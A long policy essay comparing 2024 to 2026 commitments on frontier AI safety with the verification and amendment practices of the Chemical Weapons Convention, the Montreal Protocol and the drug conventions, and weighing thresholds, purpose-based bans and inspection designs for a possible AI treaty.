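The same two countries are missing from the latest appeal on AI. Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission have signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. The Netherlands is the only signer with leverage over the chip supply. The signers ask companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They ask UN members only to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together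 when models pass certain capability thresholds. Garekar describes the appeal as a demand for binding government oversight, which is stronger than the text. At a follow-up meeting on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister proposed an international trial of incident reporting, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

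The UN Security Council can bind all UN members without a new treaty. In 2004 it required them all to adopt laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. However, any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can block such a resolution.

On 23 September 2026 the Council heard from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Altman asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reports, and secure channels for companies and governments to share them. Amodei told the ministers that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole if people managed it badly, and that the problem was bigger than any one company. Both promised to slow down if they saw a threat, but ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) points out that both companies had released new models within the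 past week. The companies had no vote on the Council. The United States did, and the day before, Trump had told the UN that it "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI.

### What companies have signed

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks describing how they would measure severe risks and what level of risk they would find intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. The signers included Zhipu, a Chinese developer, alongside OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and a few more companies joined later. Most of the big American developers had published something by the February 2025 deadline. Several other signers hadn't, and they suffered no penalty. The US government put Zhipu on an export blacklist in January 2025, despite its signature, for allegedly helping China's military.

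Six days after the Security Council session, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Altman was not among them, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company. The text fits on one page. As Mascellino explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

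- The company monitors its models during training and deployment, looking for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

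The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in Singh, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*, 2026).

Unlike the Seoul commitments, none of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop. The auditors' findings go to the company's own board and don't have to be shared with a government or other countries. Nvidia signed, but the layers don't cover who may buy its chips, and they don't cover users or open-weight models. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he also talked of a ten-person board to police AI safety but didn't name any members. Wheeler objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact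 is not enough* (2026) that each company can still decide how far its own oversight goes. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies already did some of these things or had promised to. The outside audit may still be useful if the auditors get enough access and can publish what they find.

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, and to build in ways to shut a model down, even during training or internal use. The governments include France, Britain, Japan and Canada, but again not the United States or China.

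| Company | Seoul, 2024 | White House, September 2026 | Paris, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Joined later | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI (France) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Zhipu (China) | Yes | No | No |
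| Oracle | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | No | No | No |

The White House accord does not include Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI compute, or any Chinese developer. But in December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies made safety promises to a Chinese industry body, so American and Chinese developers have at times made similar promises to different audiences.

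A company's signature would have some practical value. A company can let auditors into its offices without a warrant and halt its own training run without waiting for a parliament. If it falsely tells the public that outsiders check its models, American regulators can pursue it for deception. But it can't commit its rivals, and a later chief executive can drop the promise without giving a foreign government any claim under international law. A developer that rents its computers also can't invite inspectors into somebody else's data centre.

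A company's own government can overrule it at any time. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter to treat its newest models as subject to export controls. Dodge and Hochberg found the wording so vague that they couldn't tell whether the controls covered the models, their use or both. Anthropic withdrew the models from public release.

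## How have earlier treaties dealt with goods that millions of people use?

Most homes contain detergent, a refrigerator and some medicine, and treaties cover chemicals used in each. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the drug conventions concentrate on production and cross-border trade. None of them sends inspectors to people's homes, and they leave the regulation of customers to national law.

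### Nerve gas, ink and shampoo

Inspectors can't check every chemical, so the Chemical Weapons Convention puts the most worrying ones on three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. *Controlled Chemicals*, a guide from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, gives examples. Schedule 1 contains weapons and poisons with very few peaceful uses, such as ricin, and no country may hold more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which can be made into mustard gas but is also used in water-based ink. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as triethanolamine, which can be made into another kind of mustard gas but is also in shampoo, bubble bath and household cleaners.

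Most chemicals have two thresholds. Above the first, a government must declare a site to the OPCW, and above the second, inspectors may visit it.

| Chemicals at the site | Declaration, amount per year | Inspection, amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Almost any production | Any declared production site |
| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
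| Schedule 2: ingredients for weapons | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Inspection also depends on what a site does with the chemical. For Schedule 2, the treaty counts production, processing and consumption, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII*. For Schedule 3, it counts only production, according to acts.co.za's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VIII*. An ink factory that uses more than 10 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year can therefore expect inspectors, while a shampoo factory can buy any amount of triethanolamine without being inspected for it. So the treaty reaches some business users, where the chemical is dangerous and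 the users are few, but it doesn't affect the people who use the shampoo.

The unlisted chemicals in the last two rows are ordinary industrial products. Inspectors visit the plants that make them because the same equipment could make more dangerous chemicals. These plants make up more than four-fifths of all declared sites.

### Two hundred visits a year

By the end of 2024, 80 countries had declared 5,502 industrial sites, of which 5,072 were large enough to inspect, according to the OPCW's annual report (2025). Inspectors made 200 visits that year, to 11 of the 28 Schedule 1 sites, 42 of the 229 Schedule 2 sites, 10 of the 374 Schedule 3 sites and 137 of the 4,441 other plants. At that rate, a Schedule 2 site gets a visit every five or six years on average, and an ordinary chemical plant about every 32 years.

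The OPCW made 241 industry visits a year before the pandemic but only 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, and the number still hasn't fully recovered. Its latest budget decision (OPCW 2025) provides for 210 visits in 2026 and 241 in 2027. Total spending for 2026 is about €83 million, of which €33 million is for verification. India (2025) complained about the 210 visits planned for 2026 and told the other members that 241 would only restore the pre-pandemic level.

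The treaty also limits how many inspections a country can receive each year. For Schedule 3 sites and plants making unlisted chemicals, the maximum is three plus 5% of the country's declared sites, or 20 if that is lower, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part IX*. A country with 100 sites can receive eight inspections a year, while countries with 340 or 1,000 sites can each receive 20. This favours countries with big chemical industries, though inspections still accumulate over the years. China had its 500th industry inspection in 2024, according to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office.

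For a company, an inspection is a nuisance that lasts a few days at most. According to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), an ordinary plant gets at least 120 hours' notice of a visit, which may last up to 24 hours. A Schedule 2 site gets at least 48 hours' notice, and the visit may last up to 96 hours. Usually two to four inspectors come, escorted by British officials who help the firm protect its trade secrets. The inspectors hear a briefing, look around the plant and compare the firm's records with what Britain declared.

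National law covers far more people than the OPCW's inspectors do. About 350 British organisations report their chemicals to the government each year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The government asks about Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals in any quantity, so a university laboratory might have to report a small bottle. The OPCW receives only a national total for these small amounts. It made five visits to Britain in 2025, three of them to industrial plants.

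### What Syria left out

Inspectors make routine visits to check whether declarations are true, and they mostly find paperwork problems. In 2024 they recorded no "uncertainties", the OPCW's term for doubts they couldn't settle, but after 108 visits they asked for more information in future declarations. Trade records are less reliable. Both the exporting and the importing country are supposed to report a shipment of scheduled chemicals. For 2023 the OPCW compared 807 large shipments and found discrepancies in 567 of them. Most are probably clerical errors, but so many discrepancies would make a real diversion hard to spot.

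A government can also leave a site out of its declaration. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. It declared more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents, and an international mission removed and destroyed them. The OPCW kept finding gaps in the declaration, and Syria amended it 20 times, adding a production plant, four research and development sites and six chemical agents. Syrian forces also continued to use chemical weapons, including chlorine, which is not on any of the treaty's schedules.

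The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) concludes that the old Syrian government tried "continually, but unsuccessfully" to mislead the OPCW. The attempt failed in the sense that the OPCW never accepted Syria's declaration as complete, but the OPCW couldn't get a full account until Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The OPCW (2026) reports that in August 2025 chemical weapons experts from the old government told it about a location with undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons, and that inspectors went there in 2026.

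For such cases, the treaty allows challenge inspections of any site, declared or not, with 12 hours' notice. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's executive council can stop one. Yet no party has ever requested one, even in Syria. A shortage of members is not the treaty's main weakness, since it has 193 parties and only Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan are outside it.

### Counting refrigerants without counting refrigerators

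The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts gases that damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The best known are CFCs, once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Every member of the United Nations is a party to the treaty, which operates without international inspectors.

The treaty limits each country's production of these gases and also its consumption, which it defines by a formula:

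consumption = production + imports − exports

Under this formula, a household that runs a refrigerator does not count as consuming the gas inside it. The treaty counts the gas only while it is in bulk, in tanks and cylinders. Once a manufacturer has put the gas into a refrigerator, the refrigerator can cross a border without changing either country's consumption figure. The formula also weights each gas by how much it damages ozone compared with CFC-11.

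Suppose that in one year a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12, a refrigerant, imports 200 tonnes and exports 500. Its consumption is 1,000 + 200 − 500, or 700 tonnes, which counts in full because CFC-12 has a weight of 1. The country also imports 100 tonnes of CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning circuit boards, which has a weight of 0.8 and adds 80, for a total of 780. If its figure for 1986 was 1,500 and the treaty requires it to halve that, it is 30 over its limit of 750. The government can fix this by licensing 30 fewer tonnes of CFC-12 imports. The government needs records from only a few factories and customs posts, even if the country has ten million refrigerators. Closing a factory and importing the same amount of gas wouldn't help the country meet its limit, because imports count too.

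Under the Montreal Protocol, which phases out ozone-depleting gases, each government sends its production and trade figures to a secretariat in Nairobi once a year. A committee of ten parties deals with countries that miss their limits, and richer members pay into a fund that helps poorer ones switch to other gases. The treaty was easy for refrigerator owners to accept because they could keep their old refrigerators, and new ones with a different gas kept food just as cold. People who lost access to a powerful AI model might not find the replacement as good.

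The Montreal Protocol bans trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. Its drafters also considered banning imports from those countries of goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, such as electronics cleaned with CFC-113. The parties decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. Trager and colleagues' plan to keep out goods made with uncertified AI would run into the same difficulty.

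People evaded the Montreal Protocol in two main ways, by smuggling and by illegal production. In the 1990s smugglers brought CFCs into the United States, where many cars still had air conditioners that needed them and the legal gas had become expensive. Some passed the gas off as recycled, which the treaty's formula doesn't count. Illegal production was the larger problem. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and campaigners found small foam factories there that used CFC-11 because it was cheap. China cracked down, and emissions fell again.

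The false production figures were discovered because the gas eventually escapes into the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it. An AI model run in secret leaves no such trace in the atmosphere.

### From the poppy field to the pharmacy counter

The drug conventions also use national totals, but for future years as well as past ones. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 covers opium, morphine, cocaine and cannabis, among others. Later conventions added drugs such as amphetamines, and the chemicals used to make drugs. Nearly every country has joined.

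Each year a government estimates how much of each narcotic drug its country will need for medicine and research. It sends the estimates to the International Narcotics Control Board, a panel of thirteen experts with a staff in Vienna. If a government sends nothing, the board makes an estimate for it. Afterwards the government reports how much the country made, imported, exported and used, and the board checks the figures for inconsistencies.

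The estimate also limits trade. Suppose a country expects to need 100 kg of morphine and has imported 90 kg by September. A hospital supplier then orders another 30 kg from abroad. Each shipment needs an import permit and an export permit, and the exporting country shouldn't allow more than 10 kg to leave unless the importing government first raises its estimate. An order far above a country's needs may mean somebody plans to sell the drug illegally.

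The board can visit a country with its government's agreement, but it doesn't inspect pharmacies. Governments license and inspect the manufacturers and wholesalers, and patients need a prescription. These controls also keep morphine from people dying of cancer in many poor countries, partly because officials worry more about addiction than about pain, and submit estimates that are too low.

These rules work fairly well on licensed factories. In the 1920s traffickers got much of their heroin from legal manufacturers in Europe, and that trade shrank once governments had to account for what their factories made. Some of the production moved to places with weaker controls, and later to secret laboratories. Many thousands of small farmers now grow the poppies used to make illegal heroin, and they don't report their harvests to the International Narcotics Control Board.

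When small methamphetamine producers multiplied in the United States, the government restricted sales of an ingredient in ordinary cold pills. People had learned to make the drug at home from this ingredient, a decongestant called pseudoephedrine, and police recorded about 24,000 incidents involving home laboratories in 2004. A 2006 federal law moved the pills behind the pharmacy counter, limited how much anyone could buy, and required buyers to show identification and sign a logbook. Incidents fell to about 7,000 by 2007 but rose to about 15,000 by 2010, as producers found a simpler method and paid other people to buy pills for them. Meanwhile, large laboratories in Mexico switched to a different starting chemical and took over most of the market.

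In this case, control reached ordinary customers through national law, after production had spread to thousands of kitchens. Millions of people with colds had to give their names, but they could still buy the drug easily. If small firms and individuals can run a dangerous AI model on their own, governments may well be tempted to check customers in the same way.

### Who does the inspecting

At Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, two teams used a database of past agreements to ask what kind of inspector an AI treaty would need. They worked during a research event in April 2026 that lasted two days, so their results are a quick first look. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They sorted the inspectors into three kinds:

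- **Party-on-party:** the parties inspect one another. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.
- **Agreement-established:** the treaty creates its own organisation, such as the OPCW.
- **Delegated:** the treaty uses an organisation that already exists, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty uses the IAEA.

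Treaties between two countries almost always leave inspection to the parties themselves. *Who Watches?*, the second team's analysis of the same data (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues), reports that parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 bilateral cases. In treaties with more members, the parties inspect each other in 53% of cases, a body set up by the treaty inspects them in 26%, and an outside body does so in 21%.

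An international body makes inspections easier to organize when a treaty has many members. Two countries need only one pair of inspection teams, but if each of 100 countries inspected all the others, they would have to arrange 9,900 sets of visits. An international body is also harder to accuse of bias. Chennery and colleagues found that such bodies handle 9 of the 13 procedures for checking an accusation, although they account for only about a fifth of all the arrangements in the database. That suggests governments most want a neutral party when one of them accuses another. But these procedures may go unused, as the OPCW's challenge inspections have.

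Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that international bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as parties that inspect each other. The IAEA has cameras and seals in nuclear plants, and the organisation for the treaty banning all nuclear tests has a network of 337 facilities to detect explosions. They conclude that an AI treaty should monitor computers continuously and send people mainly when something looks wrong. The difference may depend more on what inspectors look for than on who they are, since a nuclear explosion shakes the ground far away and a camera can watch a storage room full of uranium. Large data centres would also suit remote monitoring, because they use so much power.

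They are wrong to infer that a promise not to interfere with another country's satellites and sensors would be new in a multilateral AI treaty. Every such promise in their data is in a bilateral treaty, but 22 countries made the same promise in the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. This helps their proposal, because it means a large group of governments has already accepted the idea.

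Their design for an AI treaty has three layers. A global network would first collect data on electricity use, chip exports and patterns of cloud use, along with data that companies volunteer. Inspectors would then visit sites where the data looked odd or where a party asked for a check, and would make routine visits to the most important sites. Finally, some anomalies in computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government had to accuse another, which countries hesitate to do when the accused is a friend of a great power. Governments might still refuse to accept automatic inspections of their most valuable companies, especially if the system raised false alarms. Detailed data on cloud use could also reveal a good deal about end users.

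The new organisation would probably be small. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, an average of more than two per facility, so nuclear sites get far closer attention than chemical plants. An AI inspectorate of similar size could manage a few dozen developers and some hundreds of large data centres, but if 100 inspectors had to watch a billion users, each would be responsible for ten million people.

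An AI inspectorate would find it harder to hire inspectors than the OPCW does. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of OPCW and IAEA inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experience because it makes inspectors leave after seven years, but an AI inspectorate could avoid that rule. Inspection rules from 1997 still largely suit chemical weapons, whereas AI changes so quickly that its inspectors might need new rules every year or two.

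### When a copy leaves the original behind

Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors could use a neutron detector to tell one type of missile from another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no instrument can yet identify a harmful AI system in this way. Researchers are studying what happens inside models, but they don't yet have evidence that all experts would accept. That gap may narrow as the research improves.

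Unlike AI models, the goods covered by earlier treaties can't be copied, and that difference will remain. A tonne of thiodiglycol that goes into ink can't also go into mustard gas. A cylinder of CFC-12 can be in only one country at a time, and a patient who takes a dose of morphine uses it up. Supplying more customers means making more, which takes more raw materials and more shipments, so a treaty can require monitoring of factories without requiring it in homes.

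The Montreal formula doesn't work for AI models. Suppose a country trains one model and exports a copy. Its consumption is one minus one, or zero, but it still has the model. The country that received the copy has imported one model, but could have a thousand by the next morning without importing anything else. The stock of CFCs in people's kitchens also shrinks as old refrigerators break down, whereas a file of model weights doesn't wear out, although people may stop using it.

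Chips are more like refrigerants, because each chip is in only one place and a country's yearly gain can sensibly be calculated as production plus imports minus exports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports the view that the chemical treaty's control of ingredients is a strong analogy for controls on compute, but warns that chips, unlike nuclear material, give off no radiation that border guards could detect. Chips also stay useful for years, so a treaty would have to track those already sold as well as each year's production. With good records, it could limit how much training a country did and how many copies of a model the country ran at once, but it couldn't recover copies that people had already downloaded.

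## How can a treaty cover uses nobody has thought of yet?

The treaties on chemicals, refrigerants and medicines list the goods they control. Their drafters could do this because they knew roughly how people would use those goods. Nobody knows this about generative AI. Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *AI #197*, part of his weekly review of AI news, that AI will gain abilities people didn't consider in advance. He wrote this just after advances in code-breaking led the US government and eight technology companies to urge a rapid change of encryption methods.

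Suppose a chemist at a pesticide company asks a general-purpose AI model how long a new insecticide will last on a painted surface. A man who wants to poison his business partner then asks the same model almost the same question about an insecticide he has stolen. Treaty drafters could write four kinds of rule for this model.

| Rule | What it catches | What it misses | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
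| A list of banned uses | The poisoner, if the list names what he is doing | Any use the drafters left out | A record of what he asked or did |
| A ban by purpose | The poisoner, whatever substance he chooses | Anyone who hides his purpose | Proof of what he intended |
| A limit on what companies build | A developer whose model is too large or too capable | Smaller models, and misuse of permitted ones | An undeclared training run or a bad test result |
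| A duty on states to prevent named harms | A government that ignored a known danger | Harm that happens despite reasonable care | The harm, and proof that the government neglected its duty |

### Naming what is forbidden

A list of banned uses is the easiest rule to follow. A company can train its model to refuse the listed requests, and a court can check whether what somebody did is on the list. Lamberth and Scharre also found in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that complete bans on a weapon have held up better in war than rules that allow it in some circumstances.

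But a list reflects what its drafters knew when they wrote it. Before the First World War, European powers outlawed poison gas released from projectiles. At Ypres in 1915, the German army released chlorine from canisters, which Lamberth and Scharre consider technically allowed by that wording. A list can also ban too much. The powers outlawed expanding bullets in war in 1899, yet many police forces now use them because they are less likely to pass through a person and hit a bystander.

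The poisoner could easily get around a list of banned uses. A ban on designing chemical weapons with AI wouldn't cover him, because he has designed nothing and only wants to know how a commercial product behaves. If the drafters widened the ban to all questions about how long poisons last, it would also cover questions the chemist asks every day.

Publishing a list can be dangerous. By the 1990s Western governments knew about the Novichoks, nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed in secret, but they didn't ask for the Chemical Weapons Convention to list them. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, explain that these governments feared exposing their intelligence sources and telling other countries about a new class of weapon. A detailed public list of the worst things an AI model can do might likewise help criminals.

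### Chemicals nobody has invented

The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not rely on their lists alone. Article II, which the OPCW publishes in full, contains the definition that Congress copied into the law used against Carol Anne Bond. Toxic chemicals and their ingredients count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. The article then sets out the permitted purposes:

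- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that don't depend on using a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

An army can store toxic rocket fuel because it intends to burn the fuel, not poison anyone with it. The ban isn't limited to the chemicals listed in the treaty's schedules, so it already covers any poison that somebody invents next year to kill people. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that using a Novichok as a weapon was illegal even when the schedules didn't list any.

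An AI treaty could copy this wording and forbid using any model except for permitted purposes. The poisoner would break the rule whatever substance he asked about, and the chemist would not. The rule would also cover kinds of fraud that nobody has tried yet.

It is hard to prove what somebody intends to do with a chemical. Kelle (2022), who worked at the OPCW for almost seven years, asks in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* how officials who monitor the treaty can know whether a chemical is meant as a weapon. Article II helps somewhat, because it allows chemicals for peaceful purposes only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of a nerve agent. Five tonnes would be far more than it needs for testing, and an inspector could see that without knowing what the director intends.

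A single short question to an AI model gives no such clue. A longer record might help if, for example, it showed that the man had also asked which poisons a coroner would miss. But he could have asked each question through a different provider.

A ban by purpose works better for specialised tools than for general models. A 1995 agreement outlaws laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Lamberth and Scharre note that it sets no limit on a laser's power and has proved successful so far. Experts can examine a laser weapon and judge what its designers intended. They could do the same with a program that sends fake bank messages and collects passwords, but a general model's design suggests only that its makers intended it for nearly any task.

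### Drawing a line through 10²⁵

Drafters can avoid having to predict how people will use a model by regulating it before anyone uses it. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing. Failing to declare such a run would be a breach, whatever the developer wanted the model for. The rule wouldn't catch a poisoner, but it would give governments warning of the model before he could use it.

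The parties would have to agree where to draw the line. *International Agreements on AI Safety* collects proposals for a lowest threshold that range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its best, and perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ in a real training run. At that rate, one chip would reach the lower threshold in

10²¹ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

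Reaching the higher threshold in the same time would take 10,000 chips. The lower threshold would therefore cover many university laboratories and a few hobbyists, while the higher one would cover only organisations with access to a large data centre.

Engineers can do this arithmetic, but they can't say how much risk a government should accept. Daley compares the choice with the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory and the United States wanted seven. Each government based its number on a political judgment about how much uncertainty it could accept, not on a seismologist's advice, and they eventually left underground tests out of the treaty.

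Any threshold would also go out of date. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing needed to reach a given score in image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If other models improved at the same rate, one that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need only about 6 × 10²³ in three years. Under one proposal, the parties would meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the figure, while the researchers Heim and Koessler suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. Specialists also disagree about whether to count only the initial training or to add later refinement and the computing a model uses to answer questions.

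A treaty could instead limit what a model is able to do, which is closer to what people fear. But *International Agreements on AI Safety* warns that testing is still an immature science. Rewording a question can change a model's score considerably, and nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability, so a set of tests has the same gaps as a list of banned uses. Good scores can also be hard to interpret. Righetti, whose work the review discusses, points out that a model that can't answer biology questions is probably no help in making a biological weapon, but one that can may still be unable to guide a beginner through the work. He suggests planning tests that would persuade a sceptical public, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make such a weapon.

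Tests will often be inconclusive, so it matters who has the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that governments will need to show that a model is dangerous, so a company could go ahead after an uncertain result. Miotti and Wasil, who have drafted their own treaty, want developers to show that their models are safe. An uncertain result would then stop the company, and the chemist would lose the model too.

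### Holding governments to the result

The fourth kind of rule applies to governments. The treaty would name a few harms, such as mass poisoning or an attack on a power grid, and each state would have a duty of due diligence to stop people under its authority from using AI to cause them. Iran broke a similar duty at the American embassy. The treaty's duty would still apply if somebody found a new way to misuse a model, because it would specify the harms but not the methods. Drafters can predict harms more easily than methods because harms such as poisoning long predate AI.

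The Genocide Convention of 1948 contains a duty like this. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys in 1995. But the court found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide, because it had influence over those forces and did nothing to restrain them. The court added that a state can break this duty only if a genocide takes place.

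An AI treaty with the same rule would have the same weakness, because nobody could prove a breach until people had been hurt. Even then, a government would usually be in breach only if it had known of a danger and ignored it. The rule would also be hard to apply to a single poisoning, which is a matter for the police.

### Europe uses several kinds at once

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, combines a list of banned uses with limits on models. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned eight practices, including reading employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database. The ban on manipulation covers systems that seriously harm people by distorting their behaviour, whether the distortion is the aim or only the effect, so prosecutors don't always have to prove intent.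 A treaty could use similar wording.

The Act has also put duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. They must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce the dangers, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

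The chemist's model would probably be above the threshold, so its developer would have to consider whether it could help people make chemical weapons. The poisoner breaks none of the eight bans, but ordinary criminal law would apply to him, as it does to poisoners who do their research in a library.

The Act's history shows how quickly gaps can appear in such a law. The Commission's first draft, published in April 2021, contained no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the negotiations, and the final text has a chapter on such models. In early 2026, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok had made sexualised images of real women and children, the European Parliament and the member governments both backed a new ban on AI tools that do this. They also backed delaying many of the rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December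 2027.

Adding a new ban to the Act requires new legislation, but the Commission can revise the Act's 10²⁵ figure unless the parliament or the governments object within a few months.

### Twenty-seven months for a nerve agent

Treaties often divide their rules in the same way, and put the details that will need updating into an annex. An ordinary amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention fails if a single party votes against it. If it passes, every government that voted for it must ratify it before it takes effect. Article XV has a shorter procedure for technical changes to the annexes, including the schedules of chemicals. After a party proposes a change, the OPCW's executive council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council is in favour and no party objects within another 90 days, the change takes effect for all parties 180 days later, without a vote in any parliament. Even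 if nobody objects, this can take about a year.

The Novichoks took longer. On 4 March 2018 somebody used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The Skripals survived, but a woman in a nearby town died that summer after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the poison.

Kelle describes how the OPCW changed its schedules. Guatemala raised the idea in April, and Russia suggested that the organisation's director-general draft a proposal, but only a party can start the procedure. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a proposal in October, and Russia submitted a rival one in November. In January 2019 the council backed the first proposal, and in February it rejected the second, largely because one of its five parts covered chemicals that didn't meet the criteria for Schedule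 1. Russia then objected to the first, which sent the dispute to the annual conference of all the parties. Russia dropped the disputed part, and on 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals. According to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, which was 27 months after the attack.

The new entries were very broad. Kelle estimates that the two main families contain at least 300 billion possible molecules. Yet on 20 August 2020, less than eleven weeks after the change, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent that combined features of two entries but fell under none of them. In April 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz had urged the parties to add a missing family that seems to fit this description.

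The attack on Navalny was still illegal, because the general-purpose criterion doesn't depend on the schedules. The gap affected only what governments had to declare and what inspectors could routinely check. Even a complete list might not have exposed the poison, since laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine don't have to declare them.

Within those 27 months, OpenAI published its first GPT model, in June 2018, and described GPT-3, which was about 1,500 times as large, in May 2020. In September 2024, it released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Twenty-seven months later, Mowshowitz described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. If an AI treaty listed dangerous models or abilities and updated the list at the OPCW's pace, the list would be several generations behind.

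### Changing the numbers without a new treaty

Some treaties can change their rules faster. Under the 1961 drug convention, a United Nations commission votes on whether to control a new drug, and the decision binds each country as soon as it receives the notice. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on a gas it already covers. If they can't all agree, a two-thirds vote is enough, and the new limits bind every member about six months later. The original treaty only halved the use of CFCs, but by 1992 the members had used this power to require rich countries to end production by 1996.

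Adding a new group of gases to the Montreal Protocol is slower, because each country must ratify the change. The members agreed in 2016 to cut HFCs, which had replaced CFCs in many refrigerators, but the United States ratified that change only in 2022.

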